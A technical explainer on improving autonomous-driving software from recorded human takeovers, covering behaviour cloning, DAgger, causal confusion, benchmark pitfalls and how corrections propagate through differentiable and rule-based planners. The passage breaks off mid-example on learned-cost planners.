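# Learning from human interventions in autonomous driving: which model structures admit corrections

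## Driving models, demonstrations and takeovers

Learning from interventions is a family of methods for improving automated driving software using recordings of moments when a person, either a professional safety tester or the car's owner, corrected it. The intervention may be a touch on the brake, a tug at the wheel or a full takeover, in which the person drives for a time before switching the automation back on. Cars already on the road produce many such recordings. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 of them for training, from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A recording's usefulness depends partly on what it contains and partly on how the software is designed. Some parts of a driving system are learned from data and others are rules written by engineers, and a correction at the steering wheel doesn't directly show which part went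 wrong.

### The parts of a driving system

Driving software performs four tasks. Perception turns camera images and laser scanner (LiDAR) distance readings into a description of the surrounding lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects the car's own course, usually as a trajectory, which is a series of future positions with a time for each. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A policy is the function that maps what the car senses to a planned path or to steering and pedal commands.

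The network in Ren and colleagues' cars takes in seven camera views and LiDAR, and has about 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It puts out 32 candidate trajectories, each with 60 positions covering the next six seconds. A further component scores the candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The network makes a new plan ten times a second, so the car drives only the first fraction of each plan. Most current models also output a trajectory, which a conventional controller turns into steering and pedal commands. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), this is because recorded trajectories make less noisy training examples than recorded steering and pedal commands.

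In the classical arrangement, engineers develop each job as a separate module, and each module passes finished results, such as boxes drawn around vehicles, to the next. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in their survey *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, grant that this makes a system easy to inspect and debug. They object that the modules pursue different targets (detection accuracy in one, safety and comfort in another) and that errors build up along the chain. An end-to-end system runs from raw sensor data to a plan and is differentiable throughout, which means that one can compute how a small change in any parameter would change the plan. Five designs recur in the research on interventions:

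- Learned perception with a hand-written planner: neural networks describe the scene, and rules written by engineers choose the manoeuvre.
- A planner that searches with a learned cost: a simple algorithm proposes many trajectories, a function fitted to human driving gives each a cost, and the car takes the cheapest.
- A modular network trained as one: perception, prediction and planning remain distinct parts but exchange internal features instead of finished results, and training adjusts them together; UniAD and VAD are much-cited examples.
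- A single network from sensors to trajectory or steering, a line that goes back to ALVINN, which in 1988 steered from a camera and a laser range finder.
- A vision-language-action model, which builds on a language model and produces words as well as a trajectory; *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for instance, adds a trajectory component to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an existing model for images and text.

Real systems do not always fit into one of these classes. The network of Ren and colleagues has separate outputs for detection, motion prediction, mapping and planning, which all use shared features. But they retrained only the planning parts on takeovers and froze the rest, so corrections could not change the network's perception.

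### Training

Training requires a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Back-propagation computes the gradient layer by layer, working backwards from the output. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size.

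Behaviour cloning applies this to demonstrations, which are recordings of a human or another expert driving. Each recording supplies pairs of a situation s and the expert's action a. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to minimise the average of ℓ(π(s), a), where π(s) is the policy's action and ℓ measures the distance between the two actions. The method is simple, and engineers do not have to define good driving because the recordings serve as the definition. However, it treats every recorded moment as independent, although on the road one small error changes the next situation and errors can compound.

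Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy without expert actions. The policy tries different actions, a reward function scores the results (typically for making progress and avoiding collisions), and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Because some of the actions it tries are dangerous, nearly all of this work happens in simulation. Some years ago, Chen and colleagues found no report of a driving network trained end to end by reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation, though they noted successes in fine-tuning networks that had first learned by imitation. Fine-tuning has since advanced. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, reports large gains for vision-language-action models on a benchmark of long simulated routes where earlier imitation-trained methods had a success rate of 0%.

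### Testing

An open-loop test runs the policy on a fixed recording and measures how far its predicted trajectory is from the one the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and each action changes what it encounters next. Open-loop testing takes few resources and uses real sensor data, but it penalises good alternatives. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a turning lane. Merging now and merging a little later are equally sound, but the test penalises whichever the human did not choose.

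Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven models and found no significant relation between distance from the recording and closed-loop performance (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. Open-loop scores that check for collisions, leaving the road and progress correlated much more strongly with closed-loop performance, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The problem seems to be largely that the distance measure judges a model by its closeness to one recorded path, and a takeover log also contains only one.

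Most closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders the sensor data and updates the scene in response to the car at every step. Jia and colleagues (2024) built *Bench2Drive* on CARLA. It has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long, covering 44 kinds of difficult situation with five routes for each. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that the models being tested were also trained in the test towns, so the benchmark is a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar places.

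Bench2Drive's two main measures are driving score and success rate. The driving score of a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70, and if it also hits another car it scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 42. The benchmark averages this score over all routes. The success rate is the share of routes with a perfect score, so both of these drives would count as failures. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD has a driving score of 45.81 and a success rate of 16.36%, while the much newer SparseDriveV2 reaches 89.15 and 70.00%. Scores are comparable only under the same protocol. The older CARLA rules also multiply in a penalty for driving too slowly, which Bench2Drive reports separately, and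 the model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

A more serious problem is that these scores don't measure the model alone. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes discards the model's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route. In some scenarios, it does this in more than half of all frames. With that behaviour switched off, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy model that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.57 under the standard controller. Ten routes is a small sample, but small differences in driving score clearly deserve little weight.

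### One takeover, second by second

Ren and colleagues' cars store 60 seconds of data for every takeover, 30 from before the human steps in and 30 from after. In one case, the car left too little room for a sanitation worker entering its path. The times below are invented to illustrate a similar event in a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

| Seconds from takeover | What happens | Who drives |
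|---|---|---|
| −30 to −3 | The car keeps to its lane without trouble | Software |
| −3 | A careful driver would start to move over; the planned path stays straight | Software |
| −3 to 0 | The human notices, decides and reaches for the wheel | Software |
| 0 to +5 | The human brakes and steers around the worker | Human |
| +5 to +20 | The human drives on normally | Human |
| +20 onwards | The human has switched the automation back on | Software |

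The human's failure to intervene in the first 27 seconds is only weak evidence of approval. The human may have been looking elsewhere, or may have tolerated a clumsy lane position that was not worth correcting. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines 6,206 takeovers. It compares approaches to a vehicle ahead in which the driver took over with approaches from the same drives, at similar starting speeds, in which the driver left the assistance on. Drivers may therefore intervene in one approach and not in another that is broadly similar. Ren and colleagues nonetheless give uneventful automated driving full weight as an example to imitate when they train the component that ranks trajectories.

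In the three seconds before the takeover (−3 to 0), the car travels 30 metres, and the log records its mistake but not what a good driver would have done instead. Simulated takeovers have the same gap. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a scripted expert program stands in for the human and takes over when a preset condition signals failure. There is no expert driving action for the second before the takeover, so the method attaches only a corrected verbal description to that second.

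Behaviour cloning can make matters worse here, because its training target for each moment is the path the car took over the following seconds. With a six-second horizon, the target for the moment two seconds before the takeover consists of two seconds of the software's faulty driving and four seconds of the human's correction. A network that copies this target will learn to head for the worker and swerve late. Ren and colleagues therefore treat every moment in the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example when they train their ranking component, and allow a better-scoring trajectory to replace the recorded one as the target.

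Once the human takes the wheel, the log contains human actions, but they start from a position that a careful driver would not have been in. A hard swerve at close range is useful for learning how to escape, but it is a poor example of how to pass a street cleaner. The calmer driving from +5 seconds is closer to an ordinary demonstration. After the handback, the software is responsible again, but a smooth finish provides little evidence about the earlier fault because the human created the good starting position.

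### What the record has to keep

A log that stored only the sensor data and the car's path would hide most of these distinctions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots in general, set out what an intervention record should preserve, and their list carries over to cars:

- the action the model proposed, including during the takeover, when the car no longer follows it;
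- the action the car executed;
- who was in control at each moment, with the handovers marked;
- what triggered the intervention;
- the outcome.

The first two can differ even when no human is present, as with the Bench2Drive controller, and anyone who then trains on the executed steering is partly training on the controller's behavior. The trigger is the hardest item to obtain from a real car, because a driver who has just avoided a collision usually leaves no explanation, whereas a simulator can record the condition that triggered the intervention. Gao and colleagues also want the purpose of each correction recorded, because a correction that pulls the car back from danger teaches something different from one that shows how to complete the task. Without the outcome, a fall in the number of interventions may mean either that the software has improved or that the humans have stopped catching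 its failures.

### Late corrections and unneeded ones

Drivers take over late partly because noticing, deciding and moving all take time. Supervising the software probably adds to the delay, because a person who expects it to cope has reason to wait and see whether it will, and by the time that is clear the best moment to intervene has passed.

Ren and colleagues try to undo the delay by shifting the human's recorded manoeuvre earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. They chose these offsets without measuring the drivers' reaction times. The shift gives sensible results for the sanitation worker and for a missed right turn. In two other cases, a night-time turn and a sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area because the manoeuvre no longer lined up with the road. Ren and colleagues therefore use the shifted paths only as candidates, alongside variants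 of the model's own plans.

The model's plans belong among the candidates because some takeovers do not correct an error. A human supervisor can feel the car's motion but may not be able to see its plan. If the car is about to brake half a second later than the driver likes, the driver brakes first, and the log records a takeover where the software might have coped. The log cannot show whether it would have, since the car never carried out the rest of the plan. Counting every takeover as a failure would then train the car to avoid acceptable manoeuvres. Ren and colleagues' ranking component ranked another trajectory above the recorded one, by the margin they required, in 34.39% of the pre-takeover moments they sampled. That figure comes from a trained network's rankings and does not separate late corrections from needless ones, so it cannot be used to estimate how often drivers make mistakes.

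### Overriding and learning

When the human takes the wheel, the car's path changes at once and the worker is safe, while the driving network's parameters stay the same. The network will make new plans from new sensor readings, but in the same situation it would make the same mistake. For robots generally, Gao and colleagues distinguish fresh observations, which can change the next action without changing the model, from training, which uses stored records to change the parameters behind later decisions. They add that new parameters need validation before release, and that a release does not by itself put them into service on any robot. Ren and colleagues retrained their model offline, on 16 graphics processors, and tested it in scenes reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of the training data.

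## Why copying recorded driving falls short

A policy cloned from recorded human driving can get into situations quite different from those in the recordings. This distribution shift is the main theoretical reason for wanting corrections as well as demonstrations. Cloning also has faults caused by regularities in the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind may not remove them.

### How a small error rate can grow

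Take a drive of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy that departs from the expert's action with probability ε, averaged over the situations in the expert's own driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of T. The worst case is T²ε, and a short argument leads to it:

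1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it meets only the kinds of situation that the recordings contain.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given decision is therefore no higher than the policy's error rate at that point in the expert's driving. Over T decisions these chances add up to at most Tε.
3. After the first mistake, the car may be somewhere that no recording covers. Training puts no limit on what the policy does there, so in the worst case every remaining decision costs 1, which makes at most T.
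4. Multiplying the two gives Tε × T = T²ε.

If the error rate is constant throughout the drive, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, leaving only the remaining half for further errors, so the total is closer to half of T²ε.

Suppose ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving for a car that makes a new plan ten times a second. A test on recordings would show an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive, but the worst-case cost is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100.

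Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do behave this way. In an example they take from Kääriäinen, a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it must rely on its own previous prediction instead, so one error makes the following predictions wrong until a second error happens to correct them. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 47 for the same ε and T.

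### DAgger

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects training examples in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert which action he or she would have taken in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
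5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also make some of the decisions during step 2, a share that shrinks each round, because early policies reach situations that later ones never will. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert drives only in the first round, often worked best.

The bound for a policy trained this way is about uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The proof starts with a drive that the policy makes alone. The expert then makes the last decision, then the last two, and so on until the expert drives the whole way. Each of these T changes alters the expected cost by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that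 decision, and these bounds add up to uTε.

In the example, the bound is 0.1 × u. If a car drifts within its lane, expert steering can return it to the middle in a few seconds, so u might be around 10 and the bound around 1. If a collision ruins the rest of the drive, u is close to 1,000 and the bound is about 100, the same as for cloning. DAgger therefore helps most with errors that a competent driver can still correct.

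Comparing 100 with 0.1 × u also makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should, because it uses the same ε for both methods. Cloning's error rate is measured in situations the expert reaches, while DAgger's is measured in situations the policy reaches, where matching the expert is probably harder. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly with uT, unlimited driving in each round, and a convex loss (one without false minima), which deep networks do not have. Ross and colleagues report that in practice DAgger beat earlier methods on two video games, Super Tux Kart (a racing game) and Super Mario Bros.

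### When cloning does better than its bound

T²ε is a worst case, and engineers have often found cloning adequate. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* by dividing problems into three regimes. Their term "covariate shift" means the same here as distribution shift.

- Easy: the policy is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly. Enough data then brings ε towards zero, and there is nothing left to multiply.
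- Hard: the policy cannot match the expert exactly, and its errors lead to situations that the expert never visits. Recordings hold no information about these, so someone has to ask the expert.
- "Goldilocks": the policy cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits all the same situations at least occasionally. If the policy meets none of them more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning costs at most C × u × T × ε extra, or T²ε if that is smaller. With C = 5 and u = 10, the worked example gives 5 instead of 100.

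The method proposed for the Goldilocks regime needs only the stored recordings and a good simulator, with no further questions to the expert. The current policy drives in the simulator, and a program estimates how much more often it meets each recorded situation than the expert did. Training then weights each situation in that proportion, and the cycle repeats. Under the paper's assumptions, the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows only in proportion to T, as with DAgger.

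The evidence for this remedy is a mathematical proof. Spencer and colleagues tried plain cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert runs for each. On most tasks it came close to the expert, scoring 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on one and 4,605 against 4,487 on another. This left almost no room for improvement, and they concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. They suspect that the middle regime is common in real applications, but they did not test this on a car. Using simulated driving in place of human corrections has since become its own line of research.

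The regime a driving problem falls into depends partly on what people choose to record. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed their scripted expert's steering during 20% of data collection and kept only its recoveries for training. A takeover on a real road is similar because it records a human driving from a position that the software reached. Even a few such recordings could give the training data rare examples of situations it would otherwise lack.

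Good results in the CARLA simulator can also hide compounding errors. Many CARLA models receive the route as target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained a network called TransFuser with target points and again with simple commands such as "turn right". In two towns not used for training, it completed 84% of the route with target points and 56% with commands. When they forced the car out of its lane, the network with target points steered towards the nearest one, which cancelled the accumulated error. If the next point lay around a corner, steering towards it could send the car into the opposite lane. The recovery depends on an accurate map, so it is weak evidence that the network has learned to correct itself.

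### Causal confusion

A cloned policy may also learn to act on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with camera images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly predicts braking. A network can reach a very low error by braking whenever the light is on, but it will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes.

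The experiments used two control tasks and three Atari games. One set of policies received the normal input, and another also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both sets had almost no error on held-out expert data. When the policies were in control, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or failed altogether. In Pong, they scored lower despite having lower validation error.

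De Haan and colleagues cite driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered only about half the distance, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for collisions, but the network that drove worse would clearly have scored better on an open-loop test.

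De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, then let it act with different inputs visible and keep the combination that earns the most reward. On the two control tasks, this took tens of trial runs. They also tried asking an expert about the situations where the versions disagreed most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger on the control tasks but did not work on the Atari games. They tried neither method on a driving task. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the case where the misleading input is the previous action, and its method needs only recordings.

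Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. The policy in these experiments can observe everything that influenced the expert, so in their view no hidden cause confuses it, and cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every situation. They blame limited data and ill-suited models, and report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated such experiments with stronger optimisation and other model classes. If they are right, collecting broader data or weighting it better may be enough, whereas de Haan and colleagues' account requires someone to break the link between the misleading input and the action. A takeover can both broaden the data and break that link, since the human may accelerate when the car's previous action was to brake.

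Developers still design around this fault. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA left out the car's past positions because a model can largely predict future positions from them. However, their network still receives current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a negative acceleration carries much the same information as the brake light. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo instead gave their models five seconds of past motion. The larger models still drove better in simulation, so past motion evidently does not ruin a large model trained on a great deal of data. These results do not show how often current models act on the wrong cue.

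### The car that stays stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found a simple case of causal confusion, which they call the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in one frame and nearly always stationary in the next. A policy trained on such frames learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble setting off again.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" compares versions of the same network trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert in one CARLA town. The NoCrash test has 25 trips at each of three traffic levels, and a trip succeeds if the car arrives in time without a significant collision. In most conditions, the networks trained on only 10 hours did best. The table gives results for a town and weather not used in training.

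| Traffic | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| Regular | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |

Timeouts can have other causes, but the number of cars that had not touched the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out also rose with the amount of data. In the training town with regular traffic, however, success rose from 83% to 87% with more data. Retraining the same network with a different random seed also changed the results, sometimes by a lot, although the empty-town task was the most stable.

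This is partly because all 100 hours came from one town, so the later hours added more waiting and lane-keeping but little variety. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which made it more likely to use visual evidence such as a clear road ahead. In tests without traffic in the new town and weather, the network succeeded on 90% of trips with speed prediction and 66% without it, though some cars still failed to move.

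Published scores make it hard to tell whether models from 2025 and 2026 have this fault. Bench2Drive's driving score does not distinguish a car that stops for good from one that fails to complete the route for some other reason. Jaeger and colleagues counted blocked cars for an earlier generation of models. In unfamiliar towns, TransFuser got stuck 0.21 times per kilometre and their improved version, TransFuser++, 0.00 times. The scripted expert got stuck 0.08 times per kilometre, so traffic, not inertia, must have caused some of these cases. At least in CARLA, imitation doesn't inevitably produce cars that stop for good.

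### Averaging over valid manoeuvres

Human drivers make different choices in the same situation, and a network that can output only one prediction cannot match them all. Suppose that half of the drivers approaching an ambiguous crossing continue at 30 km/h and half stop. Under a squared-error loss, the best single prediction is 15 km/h, which no driver chose. Under an absolute-error loss, any speed from 0 to 30 km/h does equally well. With steering, an intermediate prediction can be worse than either choice. If half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

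Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on speed. Their scripted expert drove at one of four target speeds (0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h). TransFuser, which outputs a single set of future positions, produced speeds across the whole range. To see whether this mattered, they built a version that predicts the path separately and assigns a probability to each of the four speeds. Each result below is an average over three trained networks, each tested three times on 16 routes.

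| Output | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|
| One set of future positions | 49 ± 8 | 0.70 |
| Path, with the most probable speed | 40 ± 1 | 1.25 |
| Path, with an average of the speeds weighted by probability | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 |

Averaging the possible speeds was useful. When a cyclist might cut in, the averaged speed is lower, which gives the car more time to react. Choosing the most probable speed instead increased collisions by more than half. But this experiment covers only speed, where the values in between are usually safe. The expert's path was always unambiguous, so the problem of averaging a left path with a right one could not arise.

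Whether a model averages between alternatives now depends largely on its design. Waymo's model chooses each small movement from a fixed vocabulary and can represent "left" and "right" as separate possibilities. Ren and colleagues' production network can also keep alternatives separate because it produces 32 candidate trajectories, but it then needs a reliable way to rank them. Naumann and colleagues' network still produces a single trajectory, with a navigation command that specifies which turn or lane change to make. The command cannot specify choices that are not part of the route, such as whether to pass a parked van or wait behind it.

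### More recordings

These problems may arise only because the datasets are small. The experiments on inertia used 100 hours of driving from one town, whereas companies can now collect thousands of times as much. Two industrial studies from 2025 test whether more data solves the problems.

Naumann and colleagues trained networks to output a three-second trajectory from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and tested them in regions excluded from training. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Their model receives the road layout, traffic light states and positions of other road users instead of camera images, and jointly predicts how the car and its neighbours will move over the next 11 seconds.

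In open-loop tests, Naumann and colleagues' results improve steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, according to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025). Each doubling of the data therefore gives about the same gain, so going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours helps about as much as going from 16 to 32. Baniodeh and colleagues also found steady improvement in open-loop tests. Their training loss falls as a power law in compute, and measures of trajectory accuracy improve as the loss falls.

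The closed-loop results matter more here, because errors compound only when the policy drives. Both studies report improvement in simulation, and *DriveVLA-W0* describes the NVIDIA gains as again roughly logarithmic. On a much smaller scale, Jaeger and colleagues tripled their CARLA data from 185,000 to 555,000 frames, and the driving score rose from 54 to 60, with a spread of 6 between training runs. Waymo's result seems to be the best evidence for the reply, since the training data contained no automated driving and therefore no takeovers. It also seems to conflict with the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which distance from the recording did not predict closed-loop performance. Both findings can be right, because Wang and colleagues compared models of different designs, while Waymo compared larger and smaller versions of one design.

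Scale reduces the problem, and the decline that Codevilla and colleagues saw is probably not a general law. But these studies do not show that scale eliminates the problem. In the worked example, cloning would need an ε 1,000 times smaller for its worst case to match DAgger's with u = 1. If the error fell with the square root of the amount of data, an optimistic assumption used only for illustration, that would take a million times as much data.

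Much of any extra data would also be uneventful. In the NVIDIA dataset, 91.8% of the driving is lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, their best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models. They think this may be partly because a driving model needs more data to learn less common behaviour. Takeovers are one way to find rare situations, although none of these studies measured how much ordinary driving data a takeover could replace.

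### Labelling without control of the car

DAgger would supply the missing situations, but it is hard for a human expert, who has to give the right action in every situation the policy encounters while the policy keeps driving. A scripted expert in a simulator does this easily, but a person in a car would have to turn a steering wheel that has no effect.

People steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing and feeling how the car responds, and adjusting. If the car does not respond, a driver who wants to move left will keep turning the wheel, and the log will contain a much sharper turn than the driver would make if the car responded. Spencer and colleagues describe this task as mentally demanding because the person must give quick commands without seeing their effect. Labelling the recording afterwards removes the time pressure, but the person then has to choose a steering angle from a video.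 Drawing a path is easier, but the right path over the next six seconds depends on how other road users would have reacted to it, and the recording shows only their reactions to what the policy did.

The procedure is also unsafe on a public road. Collecting labels for the situations that follow a mistake requires letting the car continue after the mistake, and early policies make many. A safety driver will take control instead. These takeovers produce natural steering with real feedback, and some versions of DAgger are built around them, letting the human decide when to step in. But DAgger's guarantee requires expert labels throughout the policy's own driving, and a takeover log has none for the seconds before the human steps in.

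## How a correction reaches a learned part of the system

A takeover log records that the human braked and the software did not. The system can learn from that difference only if training changes a parameter that contributed to the mistake. Training usually does this through a gradient path, an unbroken chain of differentiable steps from the car's action back to the parameter. The five designs break this chain in different places, and a correction that reaches a learned parameter can still change the wrong part of the system.

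### A braking error with two possible causes

Suppose the planner should brake when the gap to the vehicle ahead is below 20 metres, but the perception module reports 25 metres when the true gap is 15. The error is in perception, not in the planner's rule, but the log shows only that the car didn't brake.

Let b be the braking strength, from 0 to 1. With a hard threshold, b is 0 when the estimated distance is above 20 metres and 1 when it is below. If the estimate is 25 metres, lowering it to 24 or raising the threshold to 21 leaves b at 0. The gradient of b with respect to both the estimate and the threshold is therefore zero, so training changes neither.

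A smooth rule avoids this. Take b = sigmoid((20 − gap)/5), where the sigmoid function rises gradually from 0 to 1. At a reported gap of 25 metres, b is 0.27. If the human's full braking (b = 1) is the target and the loss is (b − 1)², the gradient follows in three steps:

1. The loss changes with b at a rate of 2(b − 1) = −1.46.
2. b changes with the gap at a rate of −b(1 − b)/5 = −0.039.
3. The product, about +0.057, is the gradient on the gap estimate.

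The threshold enters the formula with the opposite sign from the gap estimate, so its gradient is −0.057. Training lowers the gap estimate and raises the threshold, and the correction applies equally to both, regardless of which was wrong.

How far the threshold and the estimate each move depends on the network, not on which one was at fault. For a small step size η, the threshold rises by 0.057η and the estimate falls by 0.057η × S, where S is the sum of the squared derivatives of the estimate with respect to the perception parameters. If S is 100, nearly all of the correction goes to perception, but if the perception parameters are frozen, it all goes to the threshold.

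Suppose the threshold takes the blame. With the correct gap, the original planner would have braked at 0.73. To brake that hard at a reported 25 metres, the threshold has to rise to 30. This fixes the recorded scene, but it changes others:

| Situation | Reported gap | Braking, threshold 20 | Braking, threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded error (true gap 15 m) | 25 m | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Another road, correct report | 25 m | 0.27 | 0.73 |
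| Another road, correct report | 35 m | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| The first scene, after a perception repair | 15 m | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The car now brakes for vehicles that are a safe distance away, which may surprise the driver behind. When another team later repairs the perception module, the braking becomes even harsher.

A separate perception label can show whether the gap estimate or the threshold is wrong. If an annotator or an accurate LiDAR measurement puts the gap at 15 metres, training can add the loss (gap − 15)². Its gradient is 20 on the estimate and zero on the threshold. Even with a weight of 0.01, the gradient on the estimate is more than three times the one from the braking error. Once the estimate reaches 15, the braking gradient on the threshold falls from 0.057 to 0.021. It is still not zero because the braking output of 0.73 is short of full braking, so an engineer who trusts the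 rule should hold the threshold fixed. If the label were 25 metres instead, the estimate would be correct and the threshold would need to change.

Smoothing the threshold can still leave very small gradients. If the formula divides by 0.5 instead of 5, it behaves almost like the hard threshold and the gradient drops to about 0.0002. Even with the original formula, a reported gap of 60 metres gives a gradient of only 0.0001, so the worst perception error receives the weakest correction. Using −log b as the loss removes this problem, because its gradient on the estimate is 0.15 at 25 metres and 0.20 at 60.

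### Learned perception with a hand-written planner

In this design the correction usually stops at the planner. Hand-written rules contain many all-or-nothing conditions, such as "if the gap is below 20 metres, brake". The perception module adds its own, since a detector typically reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a cut-off. If its confidence in the vehicle ahead is too low, the planner receives no gap, so even a smooth braking rule has no number to adjust and the human's braking changes no learned parameter.

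The ordinary work-arounds are to correct the label for the scene and retrain perception on it, or to change the rule. Both require someone to decide first whether perception or the rule was wrong.

Another option is to make the hand-written part differentiable, as *MIND-Stack* (Jahncke and Betz, 2025) does for a small autonomous race car. A neural network estimates the car's position and heading from LiDAR, and a conventional formula computes the steering angle from the heading error and the distance to a preset line. The formula is already differentiable. To connect the steering to its result, *MIND-Stack* simulates the car's motion for two steps of 0.01 seconds each and measures its new distance from the line. This distance is the error that can then be used to adjust the network, the formula's two tuning constants, or both.

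The results show the same ambiguity as the braking example, since adjusting either part could absorb some of the error. In one test scenario, the car's average distance from the line was 25.8 cm at first. It fell to 23.3 cm when Jahncke and Betz retrained only the position network, 22.7 cm when they tuned only the constants, and 20.0 cm when they trained both. Retraining optimizes the network to output a position that makes the controller steer well, which may not be the true position, so they run an unaltered copy beside it to show where the car is. Their loss can include a term for the true position, the equivalent of the perception label above, but they used it in only one of six scenarios. The training signal was distance from a preset line, so the experiment does not test human corrections.

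### A planner with a learned cost

The cost in this design is typically a weighted sum. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) uses a planner whose cost has five terms, which penalise collisions, distance from the goal, distance from the lane centre, a heading out of line with the lane, and control effort. Choosing the lowest-cost candidate is another hard selection. A small change in a weight normally leaves the same candidate selected, so the gradient is zero.

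The usual solution is to compare costs instead of chosen paths. Some methods in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost or reward from behaviour, do this. A margin loss is zero only when the human's trajectory has a cost at least m lower than that of every other candidate. For one rival candidate, the loss is max(0, C(human) − C(rival) + m). Karkus and colleagues instead turn the costs into probabilities, with p proportional to exp(−βC), where β sets how strongly the probabilities favour lower-cost candidates. They then minimise −log p for the target trajectory. The gradient on the weights is β times the difference between the target's cost terms and the average terms over all candidates.

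The braking example shows what a margin loss does with a perception error. Suppose there are two candidates and two terms, with a weight of 2 on collision risk and 1 on effort:

- Keeping speed has a perceived collision term of 0.2 and no effort, so it costs 0.4.
- Braking has no collision risk and an effort of 1, so it costs 1.0.

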